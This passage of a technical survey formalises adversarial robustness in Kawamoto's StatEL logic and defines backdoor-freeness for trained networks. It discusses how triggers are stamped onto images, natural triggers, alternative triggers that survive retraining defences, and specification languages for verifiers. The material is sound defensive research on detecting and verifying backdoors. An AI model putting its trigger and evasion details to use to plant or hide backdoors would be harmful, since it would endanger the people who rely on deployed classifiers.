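StatEL treats each dataset as a possible world, so an attacker who perturbs a test set moves to another world. It assigns probabilities to the rows within a world but not to the worlds themselves. Kawamoto argues that defenders usually don't know in advance how malicious inputs are distributed and so need to consider the worst case. Earlier logics of probability, which Kawamoto attributes to Halpern, assign probabilities either to the objects under discussion or to the worlds. Assigning them to worlds would require a probability for each possible attack.

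The strongest requirement, total correctness, is that recall stay within $I$ in every possible world. This is far too strong to be useful, because if the classifier mislabels even one stop sign, recall is zero on the possible dataset that contains only copies of that image. Robustness limits the requirement to nearby datasets, so defining it requires a distance between datasets.

Kawamoto uses the $\infty$-Wasserstein distance. For a distance $d$ between individual images and two distributions of images $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$, it is

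$$W_d(\mu_0,\mu_1) \;=\; \min_{\mu}\ \max_{(v_0,v_1)}\ d(v_0,v_1)$$

The minimum is over couplings $\mu$, which are ways of matching the images in one dataset with those in the other, and the maximum is over the matched pairs. For two datasets of equal size, the distance is the largest difference within a pair when the images are paired to make that difference as small as possible. For example, suppose one dataset contains single-pixel images with values 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and the other contains 0.88, 0.1 and 0.52. The best matching pairs 0.1 with 0.1, 0.5 with 0.52 and 0.9 with 0.88, so the distance is 0.02. A dataset $w'$ is accessible from $w$ when this distance between their inputs is at most $\varepsilon$, which means an attacker can reach $w'$ by changing each image by at most $\varepsilon$.

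The first version of the theory left the choice of distance open, with this one recommended for the usual attacks with a pixel-wise or similar limit. Other distances would describe different attackers. Total variation, which Kawamoto uses for fairness, is at its maximum when two datasets share no images, even if every image has changed by only one grey level. A distance based on the average change would let an attacker move one image in a set of ten by $10\varepsilon$ and leave the rest unchanged.

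### The robustness formulas

Kawamoto distinguishes two kinds of attack. A targeted attack tries to force one particular wrong label, as in the well-known example in which invisible noise makes a classifier label a panda "gibbon". A non-targeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. For true label $\ell$ and target $t$, the corresponding robustness formulas are

$$\mathsf{TRobust}_{\ell,t,I}(x) \;=\; \mathsf{K}\big(h_\ell(x) \supset \mathbb{P}_I\,\neg\psi_t(x)\big)$$

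$$\mathsf{Robust}_{\ell,I}(x) \;=\; \mathsf{K}\big(h_\ell(x) \supset \mathbb{P}_I\,\psi_\ell(x)\big) \;=\; \mathsf{K}\,\mathsf{Recall}_{\ell,I}(x)$$

Here $I = [1-\delta, 1]$, where $\delta$ is the tolerated share of errors. In the second line, non-targeted robustness is recall with $\mathsf{K}$ in front of it. Kawamoto suggests adding $\mathsf{K}$ to other performance measures, such as precision and accuracy, and reports finding no earlier formalization of the resulting properties.

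In Kawamoto's paper, non-targeted robustness implies recall on the original test set, because every dataset is at distance zero from itself and therefore accessible from itself. Non-targeted robustness also implies targeted robustness for the same $I$, because an image with the correct label does not have the target label.

The proposition states the second implication for any $I \subseteq [0,1]$, but it can fail unless $I$ extends up to 1. Suppose recall stays between 0.7 and 0.9 on all nearby datasets and the classifier never uses the label "gibbon". With $I = [0.7, 0.95]$, non-targeted robustness is true, but targeted robustness against "gibbon" is false because the share of images not classified as "gibbon" is 1, which lies outside $I$. The implication is correct for $I = [1-\delta,1]$, which Kawamoto uses in the proofs.

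### Ten stop signs

Suppose a test set $w$ consists of ten photographs of stop signs. The classifier labels nine correctly and labels the tenth "warning". For two of the nine, a perturbation within $\varepsilon$ can change the label to "speed limit". The classifier's labels on the other eight images cannot change within $\varepsilon$, and a human would still recognise all ten signs after any such perturbation. With $\ell$ = "stop sign", the formulas have these truth values:

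| Formula | At $w$ | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathsf{Recall}_{\ell,[0.9,1]}$ | true | nine of the ten labels are correct |
| $\mathsf{K}\,\mathsf{Recall}_{\ell,[0.7,1]}$ | true | an attacker can spoil at most two of the nine |
| $\mathsf{K}\,\mathsf{Recall}_{\ell,[0.8,1]}$ | false | spoiling both gives a dataset with recall 0.7 |
| $\mathsf{K}\,\mathsf{Recall}_{\ell,0.9}$ | false | recall is not exactly 0.9 on every nearby dataset |
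| $\mathsf{TRobust}$ against "speed limit", $I=[0.8,1]$ | true | at most two images can get this label |
| $\mathsf{TRobust}$ against "speed limit", $I=[0.9,1]$ | false | two images can get this label at once |
| $\mathsf{TRobust}$ against "warning", $I=[0.9,1]$ | true | only the tenth image has this label |

With $I = [0.8,1]$, the classifier is robust against both targeted attacks but not against the non-targeted one, so the converse of the second implication is false. A fifth of the images can be misclassified as "speed limit" and another tenth are already misclassified as "warning", which together reduce recall to 0.7.

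The fourth row concerns notation, because a single number as a subscript in StatEL means exactly that number. Kawamoto's pedestrian example describes robustness as $\mathsf{K}\,\mathsf{Recall}_{\ell,0.9}$. Read literally, this formula would be false even if the only effect of noise were to correct a mistake. The intended interval is presumably $[0.9,1]$.

The value 0.7 comes from a general rule. An image is safe if the classifier labels it correctly throughout its perturbation set. If human labels do not change within $\varepsilon$, the lowest recall on any accessible dataset equals the share of safe images in the class. Recall can't be lower, because the classifier labels safe images correctly wherever the attacker moves them. The attacker can reach this value by replacing every unsafe image with a version the classifier mislabels. So $\mathsf{Robust}_{\ell,[1-\delta,1]}$ is equivalent to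 the earlier formula for the share of a dataset that is locally robust, except that it is restricted to one class and also requires the labels to be correct.

Precision under $\mathsf{K}$ also depends on other classes. Suppose the test set gains ten photographs without stop signs, the classifier labels one of them "stop sign", and an attacker can make it mislabel three more the same way. On the clean data, nine of the ten "stop sign" answers are correct. After the worst attack, seven of eleven are correct, so precision falls from 0.9 to about 0.64, while recall under $\mathsf{K}$ is still 0.7. In Kawamoto's driving example, poor recall under attack means the car hits pedestrians, and poor precision means it stops suddenly and may be hit from behind.

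Repeated perturbations can take a dataset outside the guarantee. Suppose one of the seven safe images changes its label at a distance of $1.5\varepsilon$. Two perturbations of $0.75\varepsilon$ each, perhaps from a sticker and then a dirty lens, can bring recall down to 0.6. So $\mathsf{K}\,\mathsf{Recall}_{\ell,[0.7,1]}$ is true but $\mathsf{K}\,\mathsf{K}\,\mathsf{Recall}_{\ell,[0.7,1]}$ is false, which means an observer can know something without knowing that they know it. Kawamoto proves that, for distances of this kind, knowing something at radius $\varepsilon+\varepsilon'$ implies knowing at radius $\varepsilon$ that one knows it at radius $\varepsilon'$.

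### Where the formulas and the definitions differ

The 2020 paper defines robustness in mathematical prose and states that the StatEL formulas express the same properties. For any image in the dataset and any perturbed version $\tilde v$ of it, the prose definition requires the classifier to give $\tilde v$ the label $\ell$ with probability above $1-\delta$, given that a human does. But $\tilde v$ is a single fixed image and the classifier is deterministic, so this probability can only be 0 or 1. The definition therefore allows no errors for any $\delta$ strictly between 0 and 1. The ten-image classifier fails it for every such $\delta$, because it mislabels the tenth image even without a perturbation.

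In the proof, Kawamoto instead takes the probability over a whole perturbed dataset. The classifier then passes with $\delta = 0.3$, which agrees with the formula. The formula is the better definition, because under the alternative the tolerance would have no effect.

Kawamoto uses the term "probabilistic robustness" differently from other work on this subject. The probability is usually over random perturbations of one image, but in $\mathsf{Robust}_{\ell,I}$ it is over the choice of image, and an adversary selects the perturbations. For a dataset with only one image, even $\mathsf{K}\,\mathsf{Recall}_{\ell,[0.01,1]}$ requires full local robustness, because one counterexample forms an accessible dataset with recall zero.

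StatEL can still use $\Delta_T$ to express robustness to random noise. Let $T$ replace each image with a very large collection of randomly perturbed copies. Then $\Delta_T\,\mathsf{Recall}_{\ell,[0.99,1]}$ requires that, averaged over the images in the class, at least 99% of the copies get the correct label. The earlier two-pixel classifier changes its label on 0.5% of uniform perturbations, so if its original label is correct, it satisfies this formula but not the version with $\mathsf{K}$.

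The order of the two operators matters when $T$ is a defence that cleans inputs before classification. Kawamoto writes the robustness of such a system as $\Delta_T\,\mathsf{Robust}_{\ell,I}$, which means that the defence cleans the dataset before the attacker perturbs it. A real attacker perturbs the input before the defence receives it, so the formula should be $\mathsf{K}\,\Delta_T\,\mathsf{Recall}_{\ell,I}$.

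These formulas can have different truth values. Suppose the dataset contains only one image, a stop sign consisting of a single pixel with value 0.6. The classifier labels an image "stop sign" if its pixel value is at least 0.5, $T$ rounds the pixel to 0 or 1, and $\varepsilon = 0.15$. In Kawamoto's order, $T$ first rounds the pixel to 1, and the attacker can then lower it only to 0.85, which is still labelled "stop sign". In the realistic order, the attacker first lowers the pixel to 0.45, $T$ then rounds it to 0, and the attack succeeds.

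### Whose label counts after the perturbation

In both robustness formulas the condition $h_\ell(x)$ comes after $\mathsf{K}$, so it refers to the label a human would give the perturbed image. Kawamoto first considers putting it before $\mathsf{K}$, as in $h_{\text{panda}}(x) \supset \mathsf{K}\,\mathbb{P}_0\,\psi_{\text{gibbon}}(x)$, but objects that this formula allows no errors and does not deal with rotations or rescalings that leave a human unable to recognise the panda. Replacing $\mathbb{P}_0$ with $\mathbb{P}_{[0,\delta]}$ would solve the first problem, so only the second is a reason to put $h$ after $\mathsf{K}$.

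Moving it lets the attacker change which images count. Suppose the classifier changes its label for the two vulnerable stop signs only under perturbations that also make them unrecognisable to a human, and that the other eight stay recognisable. If the attacker perturbs both, they no longer count, and the classifier is correct on seven of the remaining eight. The lowest recall is then 0.875 instead of 0.7, which seems fair because a classifier should not be expected to recognise a sign that no human can.

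The same rule can also count against the classifier. If the attacker can make the nine correctly classified images unrecognisable but not the tenth, only the image with the wrong label is left and recall is zero, even though the attacker has caused no new errors on recognisable signs. If the attacker can make all ten unrecognisable, no row meets the condition and the formula is false, even for a program that answers "stop sign" to everything and so never misses one.

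With $h_\ell(x)$ in front of $\mathsf{K}$, all ten images count in every accessible dataset and these effects disappear, but the classifier must then give the original label to images that have become meaningless. The two versions are equivalent when the perturbations are small enough to leave every human label unchanged. This is the safest setting for either formula, and people usually assume it when they choose a small $\varepsilon$.

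### What testing and training leave out

Kawamoto concedes that testers cannot check a formula with $\mathsf{K}$ in practical time when there are many possible worlds, and that nobody can list all adversarial inputs. If each pixel of a 28-by-28 grey image can stay the same or move one level up or down, the image has about $10^{374}$ versions, which is too many to search directly.

For recall, though, the rule about safe images lets a checker run a local robustness verifier on each image in the class and count the successes instead of listing datasets. Ten verifier runs are enough to decide the ten-image example, provided none ends in "unknown". An attack can refute the formula but not prove it. For example, the AutoAttack accuracy of 46.34% for the adversarially trained network in *PRBench* refutes a formula that requires at least 47% on all nearby datasets, but doesn't show whether one that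 requires 46% is true.

A second obstacle, which Kawamoto also notes, is that nobody can define "panda" or "pedestrian" mathematically. People can label the original test set, but with $h_\ell$ inside $\mathsf{K}$ the formula also depends on human labels for images nobody has seen. In practice a checker has to assume that the label stays constant within $\varepsilon$, and then it doesn't matter whether $h_\ell$ is inside or outside $\mathsf{K}$.

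The model does not include training, so the classifier is a fixed function. A training set can appear as a possible world, for example to compare the error on it with the error on the test set, but no operator connects a change in that set to a change in the classifier. The formulas can therefore describe how a trained network classifies perturbed or stamped images, but they cannot state that the network would have behaved the same if an attacker had altered 1% of its training examples. Kawamoto lists learning algorithms and the quality of training data among the topics the paper does not cover.

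### Later logics

Kawamoto later turned to the correct use of statistics. In *Sound and Relatively Complete Belief Hoare Logic for Statistical Hypothesis Testing Programs*, Kawamoto, Sato and Suenaga (2022) object that StatEL cannot describe the steps of a statistical procedure or show that they are correct. Their logic attaches conditions to a program that runs hypothesis tests. The precondition might be that the data come from a normal distribution and that no test has been run before, and the postcondition is a belief with a stated p-value. Holding such a belief means knowing that at least one of three things is true, namely that the hypothesis is correct, that the sample was unrepresentative by chance, or that the population did not meet the test's requirements.

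This matters for robustness claims that depend on sampling. In one of their examples, two tests compare a drug with two others. If the claim is that the drug differs from both, the p-value is at most the smaller of the two tests' p-values. If the claim is that it differs from at least one, the p-value can be as high as their sum. Someone who tests each of ten possible target labels for a backdoor at the 5% level, and raises an alarm if any test is positive, is making the second kind of claim. The probability of a false alarm is then at most 50%.

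*StatWhy* (Kawamoto, Kobayashi and Suenaga, 2024) turns this logic into a tool. Programmers annotate their code with the requirements of each statistical test, and the tool uses automatic provers to find missing ones. It cannot establish that a population is normally distributed, and it assumes that the code for each test is correct. StatEL can describe correlations in a dataset but not their causes, so *Formalizing Statistical Causality via Modal Logic* (Kawamoto, Sato and Suenaga, 2022) presents a separate logic that adds operators for interventions, such as giving a patient a drug.

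*Robust Classification in ML* (Pichler and Tagliaferri, 2026) offers an alternative logic that formalises robustness without using datasets. In this logic, a possible world is a single input, described by its features. The formula $\mathcal{R}\varphi$ is true at an input if $\varphi$ holds throughout some neighbourhood of it. Another operator expresses that every input robustly classified as an 8, for example, also has a second property, such as containing two clearly defined circles. Pichler and Tagliaferri give axioms for the logic and prove that they are complete, so every valid formula has a formal proof.

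Pichler and Tagliaferri's logic has no probabilities and no fixed $\varepsilon$. With ordinary distances between images, every input that is not exactly on a decision boundary would count as robust, because some neighbourhood of it, however small, has a constant label. They criticise an earlier logic for this reason and propose to build the neighbourhoods from human judgements about which examples a classifier must get right, such as clear stop signs, and to accept errors on unclear ones. A StatEL formula can express that 70% of stop signs are still recognised after every change of up to $\varepsilon$. $\mathcal{R}$ cannot express this, but it applies directly to a single input, such as the stop sign in front of a car.

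## Freedom from backdoors as a property of a trained network

StatEL's robustness formulas let an attacker change each image differently, but a backdoor trigger is the same for every image. A specification of backdoor-freeness therefore has to state which triggers it covers, how a trigger changes an image, and how often a trigger may succeed.

### Building the definition

The trigger family $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of triggers that the specification rules out. Pham and Sun use all 3-by-3 patches at all positions on a 28-by-28 image. With 676 positions and 256 grey levels per pixel, the family has about $3\times10^{24}$ members.

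The stamping function combines an image $x$ and a trigger $\tau$ into a stamped image $x\oplus\tau$. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, describe many kinds of stamping with a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$:

$$x\oplus\tau = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. A mask that is 1 on a small square and 0 elsewhere pastes a patch over the image. A mask of 0.2 everywhere blends a faint picture into the image.

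The last ingredients are a target label $t$, a reference dataset $D$ and a threshold $\theta$. Let $D_t$ contain the images in $D$ whose true label is not $t$ and to which the network does not already give the label $t$. The success rate of a trigger is

$$\mathrm{SR}_t(\tau) = \frac{\#\{x\in D_t : f(x\oplus\tau)=t\}}{\#D_t}$$

and the network is free of backdoors for target $t$ if

$$\forall\tau\in\mathcal{T}:\ \mathrm{SR}_t(\tau) < \theta$$

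Using $D_t$ instead of $D$ can change the verdict. Suppose 10% of the test images show a 7 and the network still labels them 7 when they are stamped with a trigger. If the trigger also sends 78% of the other images to class 7, then 80.2% of all stamped images get the label 7. That exceeds a threshold of 80%, but the trigger's success rate on $D_t$ is only 78%. Pham and Sun also leave out the images that the network misclassifies without a trigger.

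A lower threshold makes the property stricter, because if no trigger reaches 80%, none reaches 90%. But a planted trigger can fall below even the lower threshold. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 network with WaNet, a method whose trigger slightly warps the image. The warp produced the target label on only 60.29% of images, so an 80% threshold would not catch it even if the family of triggers included it.

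Some triggers work on only one class. A trigger that turns every 1 into a 7 and affects no other digit has a success rate of about one ninth over all digits, so a network with this backdoor easily passes the specification. To rule it out, the specification needs a version of the formula in which $D_t$ contains only 1s. Ten labels give 90 pairs of source and target, and the formulas for all these pairs together also cover Gu and colleagues' next-digit attack.

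### Why clean accuracy is a separate requirement

Definitions of a backdoor attack usually also require the network to remain accurate on clean images. Tao and colleagues define a network as having a backdoor vulnerability if it meets this condition, one fixed transformation sends most images of a victim class to the target label, and a human would classify the transformed images as before. They measure success by average cross-entropy loss, where each image's loss is the negative logarithm of the target label's softmax score. An image that the network does not assign to the target label has a loss of at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so an average loss of 0.069 or less guarantees a success rate of at least 90%.

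The accuracy condition rules out attacks that fail because they leave the network too inaccurate for anyone to deploy. When Pham and Sun poisoned the training data of 45 small networks, some of the networks gave every image the target label.

A safety specification should require separately that accuracy is high and that no trigger's success rate reaches $\theta$. If the definition of a successful attack includes high accuracy, and the specification only forbids successful attacks, then a network with a backdoor can meet the specification by being inaccurate. Suppose a network is 97% accurate and a trigger succeeds on 95% of images. If someone damages the network until its accuracy falls to 60%, it meets the specification even though the trigger still works. The separate accuracy requirement also excludes a network that always outputs $t$, for which $D_t$ is empty and the success rate is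 undefined.

### One trigger for most images

A robustness attack and a backdoor attack that always succeed differ only in the order of their quantifiers:

| Attack | Formula |
|---|---|
| A suitable trigger for each image | $\forall x\in D_t\ \exists\tau\in\mathcal{T}:\ f(x\oplus\tau)=t$ |
| One trigger for all images | $\exists\tau\in\mathcal{T}\ \forall x\in D_t:\ f(x\oplus\tau)=t$ |

In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) begins the definition of backdoor detection with "there is a trigger" and the definition of a nowhere robust network with "for every input". Wurm's backdoor problem has no threshold, so the trigger must work on every input $x$ in a whole region, which usually includes meaningless pixel patterns. A trigger that works on every photograph but fails on one pattern of noise therefore doesn't count as a backdoor. Using a success rate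 over a dataset avoids this problem.

One example uses images of the digits 0 to 5, three triggers and the target label 7. The table lists the labels the network gives.

| Trigger | Image of 0 | of 1 | of 2 | of 3 | of 4 | of 5 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | |
| A | 7 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1/3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 1/3 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 1/3 |

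Robust accuracy is the share of images that keep the correct label under every trigger. Here it is 0, because for each image there is at least one trigger that makes the network mislabel it. An attacker who can pick a different trigger for each image always succeeds, but one who must choose a single trigger in advance, such as a printed sticker, succeeds on at most two of the six images. The network is therefore backdoor-free for any threshold above one third.

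Suppose another network assigns the first five images to class 7 when trigger A is applied, while triggers B and C have no effect. Robust accuracy rises to one sixth, but the best success rate rises to five sixths. This network is therefore better than the first in robust accuracy but much worse in backdoor-freeness.

A network in which one trigger flips all six images would have a robust accuracy of 0, just as the first network does. So a checker that only records whether some trigger works on each image cannot determine the best success rate of any single trigger. Backdoor-freeness is a hyperproperty, since it depends on what the same trigger does to several images at once. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (2024) makes the same point about finding the lowest accuracy that an attacker can cause by adding one small perturbation to all inputs, a related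 problem with no target label. A verifier for this problem has to track that the perturbation is the same for every input.

Robustness proofs can still help rule out a backdoor, because a single trigger cannot flip more images than all the triggers in the family can flip between them. If a verifier proves for just over 10% of $D_t$ that no trigger in the family produces the label $t$, then no trigger in the family can reach a success rate of 90%. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) notes that certified robustness protects a network against backdoors that act as small perturbations. However, the proofs must cover the changes that a trigger can make. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes formal verification of backdoors as a search for an input that is almost identical to a clean one and activates the backdoor. If "almost identical" means that each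 pixel may change only slightly, this search excludes a white patch on a dark background.

### The property as a modal formula

Kawamoto does not formalise backdoors. StatEL's operators are nevertheless sufficient to construct a formula for backdoor-freeness, and the construction needs only a new accessibility relation. For a trigger $\tau$, let $T_\tau(w)$ be the dataset that results from stamping $\tau$ on every image in $w$ and recording the network's new labels. The relation links a dataset to each of its commonly stamped copies:

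$$R_{\mathcal{T}} = \{(w,w') : w' = T_\tau(w)\ \text{for some}\ \tau\in\mathcal{T}\}$$

Write $\mathsf{K}_{\mathcal{T}}$ for "on every dataset accessible under $R_{\mathcal{T}}$". With $h_t$ for the human label and $\psi_t$ for the network's label, as before, the formula is

$$\mathsf{BackdoorFree}_{t,\theta}(x) = \big(\neg h_t(x)\wedge\neg\psi_t(x)\big) \supset \mathsf{K}_{\mathcal{T}}\,\mathbb{P}_{[0,\theta)}\,\psi_t(x)$$

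The condition before $\supset$ selects $D_t$. The rest of the formula requires that, whichever trigger someone stamps on all of these images, the share that the network labels $t$ stays below $\theta$.

In the six-image example, $R_{\mathcal{T}}$ leads to three datasets, one per trigger, and the network labels a third of the images in each as 7. If an attacker could choose a trigger separately for each image, there would be $3^6 = 729$ choices, including one that makes the network label all six images as 7. Kawamoto's relation for robustness allows such mixtures, because it limits only how far each image moves. Targeted robustness against $t$ for every other true label, with a tolerance $\delta$ below $\theta$, therefore implies backdoor-freeness, provided that stamping leaves human labels unchanged and the allowed distance covers every trigger. For 3-by-3 patches, the distance could be the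 number of changed pixels, with a limit of nine.

Unlike Kawamoto's relation, $R_{\mathcal{T}}$ links a dataset to itself only if the family $\mathcal{T}$ includes a trigger that changes nothing. Two operators in a row, $\mathsf{K}_{\mathcal{T}}\mathsf{K}_{\mathcal{T}}$, cover an attacker who applies two patches to every image, but a single $\mathsf{K}_{\mathcal{T}}$ does not.

Because the human label comes before $\mathsf{K}_{\mathcal{T}}$, the formula treats a stamped image as if it still showed the original object. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* gives a counterexample in which a horizontal line at the top of a handwritten 1 turns it into a 7, so the network's answer should change. If the dataset contains only 1s and the target is 7, the formula counts these correct answers as a successful attack. On a dataset of all digits the effect is small, because the line turns only the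 1s into 7s.

### Triggers outside the formula

The formula covers input-dependent triggers only if the stamping function describes them. If an arbitrary function $g$ that changes each image in its own way replaced the patch, the order of the quantifiers would no longer matter, and any collection of per-image attacks would count as a trigger. In the six-image example, $g$ could apply A to the first two images, B to the next two and C to the rest, for a success rate of 100%. Pham and Sun exclude general input-specific triggers for a similar reason, because ruling them out would include solving the whole problem of local robustness.

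A useful family has to limit how $g$ can depend on the image. A fixed colour filter or a fixed warp is simple enough to count as one trigger. It is harder to decide whether the "dynamic" triggers that Tao and colleagues study should count as one, because a trained generator chooses a patch and its position for each image. For a normally trained DenseNet-161, they found a generator that made the network classify every cat in their sample as a bird. That result is weaker evidence of a backdoor than a fixed patch would be, because a flexible generator can learn a separate attack for each image.

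Other triggers are fixed but lie outside the family. Attackers have used stripes, simulated reflections in glass, photo filters and combinations of two ordinary objects, such as an aeroplane added to a picture of a car. A proof that no small patch works does not rule these out. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* lists triggers in the frequency spectrum and composite triggers among those that formal verification misses.

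Under Pham and Sun's definition of a trigger, a network can be free of backdoors of one patch size and still have a smaller trigger. This contradicts their suggestion that a user who does not know a trigger's shape can soundly verify a larger square that covers it. Suppose that two particular pixels have the same value in every image, black in half of the images and white in the other half, and that the network outputs $t$ whenever a third pixel is white and the first two match. Painting the third pixel white then works on every image. A larger patch that also covers one of the matching pixels gives that pixel the same value in every image, so the patch works on only half of them. The network is therefore free of backdoors of the larger size at $\theta = 0.9$, even though it has a one-pixel trigger that always works.

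Whether a network has a backdoor also depends on which pixel values a trigger may use. Wurm constructs a tiny network with one input pixel that outputs the target label when the pixel is one half, but never when it is 0 or 1. If real triggers can only be black or white, the network has no backdoor, yet a search over all values in between will report one. Wurm suggests this may be why programs that reconstruct triggers by gradually adjusting pixel values often find patterns that nobody planted.

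### Triggers that nobody planted

A simpler explanation is that many of these patterns are real triggers in clean networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced universal adversarial perturbations in 2017, according to *CaptionFool* (2026). Such a perturbation is a single small change that makes a classifier wrong on almost all images, including ones not used to find it, and it often works on other networks. Researchers later extended the attack to object detection and to labelling the regions of an image (*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, 2026).

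A universal perturbation has no particular target, so it does not always violate backdoor-freeness. If it fools a ten-label classifier on 90% of images and spreads the errors evenly over the nine wrong labels, each target label has a success rate of about 10%. It violates the property when the errors are concentrated on one label and the family includes the perturbation. Pham and Sun seem to have found such cases. In a small network trained on clean digits, their program produced 3-by-3 triggers for the labels 2 and 5 with success rates of at least 80%. They suggest that universal perturbations and the fairly low threshold may explain the result.

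Tao and colleagues searched much more widely, examining 56 normally trained networks downloaded from the internet. They found 315 triggers, with at least one in every network. For a VGG16 image classifier, they found a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels that made the network give 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images the same label. This patch covers less than 1% of the image, while the planted patch they compared it with covers 4.6%. They also looked for triggers in the frequency spectrum, where no earlier attack had served as a model, and reached an average success rate of 89.40% in 20 networks. In a text classifier, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed the network's classification of 90% of film reviews.

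Ordinary objects can also act as natural triggers, and natural backdoors appear in other kinds of models. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) cites the tennis ball as a natural trigger in ImageNet, and argues that without strong assumptions about the data, nobody can distinguish a planted trigger from a feature that was already there. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) investigates natural backdoors in language models for program code. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, covers natural trojans in traditional networks and large language models.

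The word "backdoor" often implies both that a trigger in the family reaches the success rate $\theta$ and that someone planted it. The formula covers only the success rate, so a network can fail it without having been attacked, as the VGG16 network does for patches of that size, or satisfy it for all patches despite having a planted photo-filter trigger.

For someone who wants to use a network safely, behaviour is the right thing to specify, because an attacker who discovers a natural trigger can exploit it as easily as a planted one. Tao and colleagues compare both kinds to vulnerabilities in ordinary software, which are dangerous whether or not a programmer put them in on purpose. Whether a trigger was planted matters for other decisions, such as whether to trust the supplier's next network. Because natural triggers are common, a violated formula is poor evidence that someone planted one.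 Establishing a trigger's origin requires evidence about the training data or process, which the trained network alone may not provide.

### Alternative triggers

Provenance is also a poor guide to whether a repair has worked. A developer who discovers a planted trigger can retrain the network until that trigger stops working, but this establishes $\mathrm{SR}_t(\tau) < \theta$ for only one $\tau$, and backdoor-freeness requires it for every trigger. A planted trigger normally has altered versions that also activate the backdoor, which *BELT* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) calls "fuzzy triggers".

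In March 2026 Abad and colleagues reported that such repairs leave a wider weakness behind. They divide a network into a part $\varphi$ that turns an image into a list of internal features and a part $g$ that turns the features into a label. An alternative trigger is any transformation $\pi'$ that differs from the planted one but moves images into the same "backdoor region" of the feature space, so that

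$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[g(\varphi(\pi'(x))) = t\big]\ \text{is large}$$

Read literally, the definition includes the planted trigger with one pixel slightly altered. The experiments look for triggers that differ more from the planted one. They first estimate the direction in which the backdoor shifts features by taking the difference between the average features of clean images and those of triggered images. They then adjust the pixels of a new image step by step so that the network gives it the target label and its features move in that direction.

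They tested four methods of planting a backdoor in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, against two defences that retrain the network. BAN retrains it while disturbing its neurons, and NAD retrains it with a clean network as the teacher. The table gives the backdoors' success rates after each defence.

| Planting method | Planted trigger after BAN | Alternative after BAN | Planted trigger after NAD | Alternative after NAD |
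|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| WaNet | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| Blend | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| Input-Aware | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

With ten labels, a success rate near 10% is no better than chance, so both defences nearly always disabled the planted trigger. The alternatives still worked on 63% to 87% of images. The paper's introduction reports a success rate above 90% for the alternatives after defences, but all eight of these results are lower.

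The results do not show that the repaired networks violate backdoor-freeness. Abad and colleagues compute a separate change for every image, so their $\pi'$ is an unrestricted input-dependent trigger, and the experiment has the quantifier order of a robustness attack. They leave universal alternative triggers, where one perturbation works on many images, to future work. If the family included a universal alternative with a success rate of at least $\theta$, that trigger would violate the formula.

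It is also unclear how much of the attack's success is due to the backdoor. Ordinary networks are easy to attack one image at a time, as the *PRBench* results show. On the unrepaired BadNets network, a standard attack that ignored the feature direction produced the target label on 98.18% of images, with pixel changes of at most 8/255 of the full range. Running the same attack on networks that never had a backdoor would settle the matter, but for clean networks Abad and colleagues report only that the planted trigger has no effect.

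Their better evidence comes from moving the features of 100 clean images along the feature direction in a backdoored network, which raised the average softmax score of the target label from about 7% to nearly 100%. This supports the idea that the planted backdoor works through a shared direction that other inputs might exploit. They made this measurement before applying any defence, so it does not establish that the direction survives the repair.

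## Specification languages that verification tools can read

A verifier can check a formula about robustness or backdoors only if it can read the language of the formula. Existing languages differ mainly in whether a formula can refer to several inputs, several networks, the images in a dataset, or probabilities. StatEL has a probability operator, but none of the tools below can read StatEL formulas.

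The two-pixel classifier with scores $3x_1$ for "stop sign", $3x_2$ for "speed limit" and 1 for "warning" is a convenient test case. It is not locally robust at $(0.6, 0.5)$ with $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

### SOCRATES

*SOCRATES* (Pham, Li and Sun, 2020) presents a platform on which several analysis programs share one input format. The user supplies a JSON file, which is a text file of named fields, containing the network, the property and the choice of program. Every property has the form

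$$\forall \bar x.\ \psi_{pre} \Rightarrow \psi_{post}$$

Here $\bar x$ stands for one or more inputs to the network, and each condition combines equations and inequalities with "and" and "or". These can use the network's output vector $M(x)$, its label $L(x)$, linear functions, single entries such as $x[3]$, and three measures of distance. With $x_0 = (0.6, 0.5)$ and $d_i$ for the largest change in any pixel, local robustness in the example is

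$$\forall x.\ d_i(x, x_0) \le 0.1 \Rightarrow L(x) = L(x_0)$$

Users who would rather not write formulas can fill in a template with the fields `"robustness": "local"`, `"x0"`, `"distance": "di"` and `"eps": "0.1"`.

Because $\bar x$ may contain several inputs, the language also covers hyperproperties. Its fairness example requires two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as race, to receive the same label. The template for global robustness is less useful because it requires $L(x) = L(y)$ for all inputs $x$ and $y$ within a distance $c$ of each other, which no classifier with two or more labels can satisfy.

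The grammar has no existential quantifier. Every variable is an input to the same network, and users can include a dataset only by writing its values into the formula as constants.

### Probability in the engine, not the language

*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2022) compares its language with SOCRATES and says that SOCRATES supports probabilistic queries, such as "no more than 10% of inputs violate the property". However, the published grammar of SOCRATES has no symbol for a probability.

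According to the platform's description, the user gives the required probability $\theta$ to a statistical engine, one of the platform's analysis programs, along with three settings for its error tolerance. The assertion itself still begins with "for all" and cannot express the 10% requirement. The discrepancy arises because a complete SOCRATES file also includes the engine's settings, which supply the missing probability.

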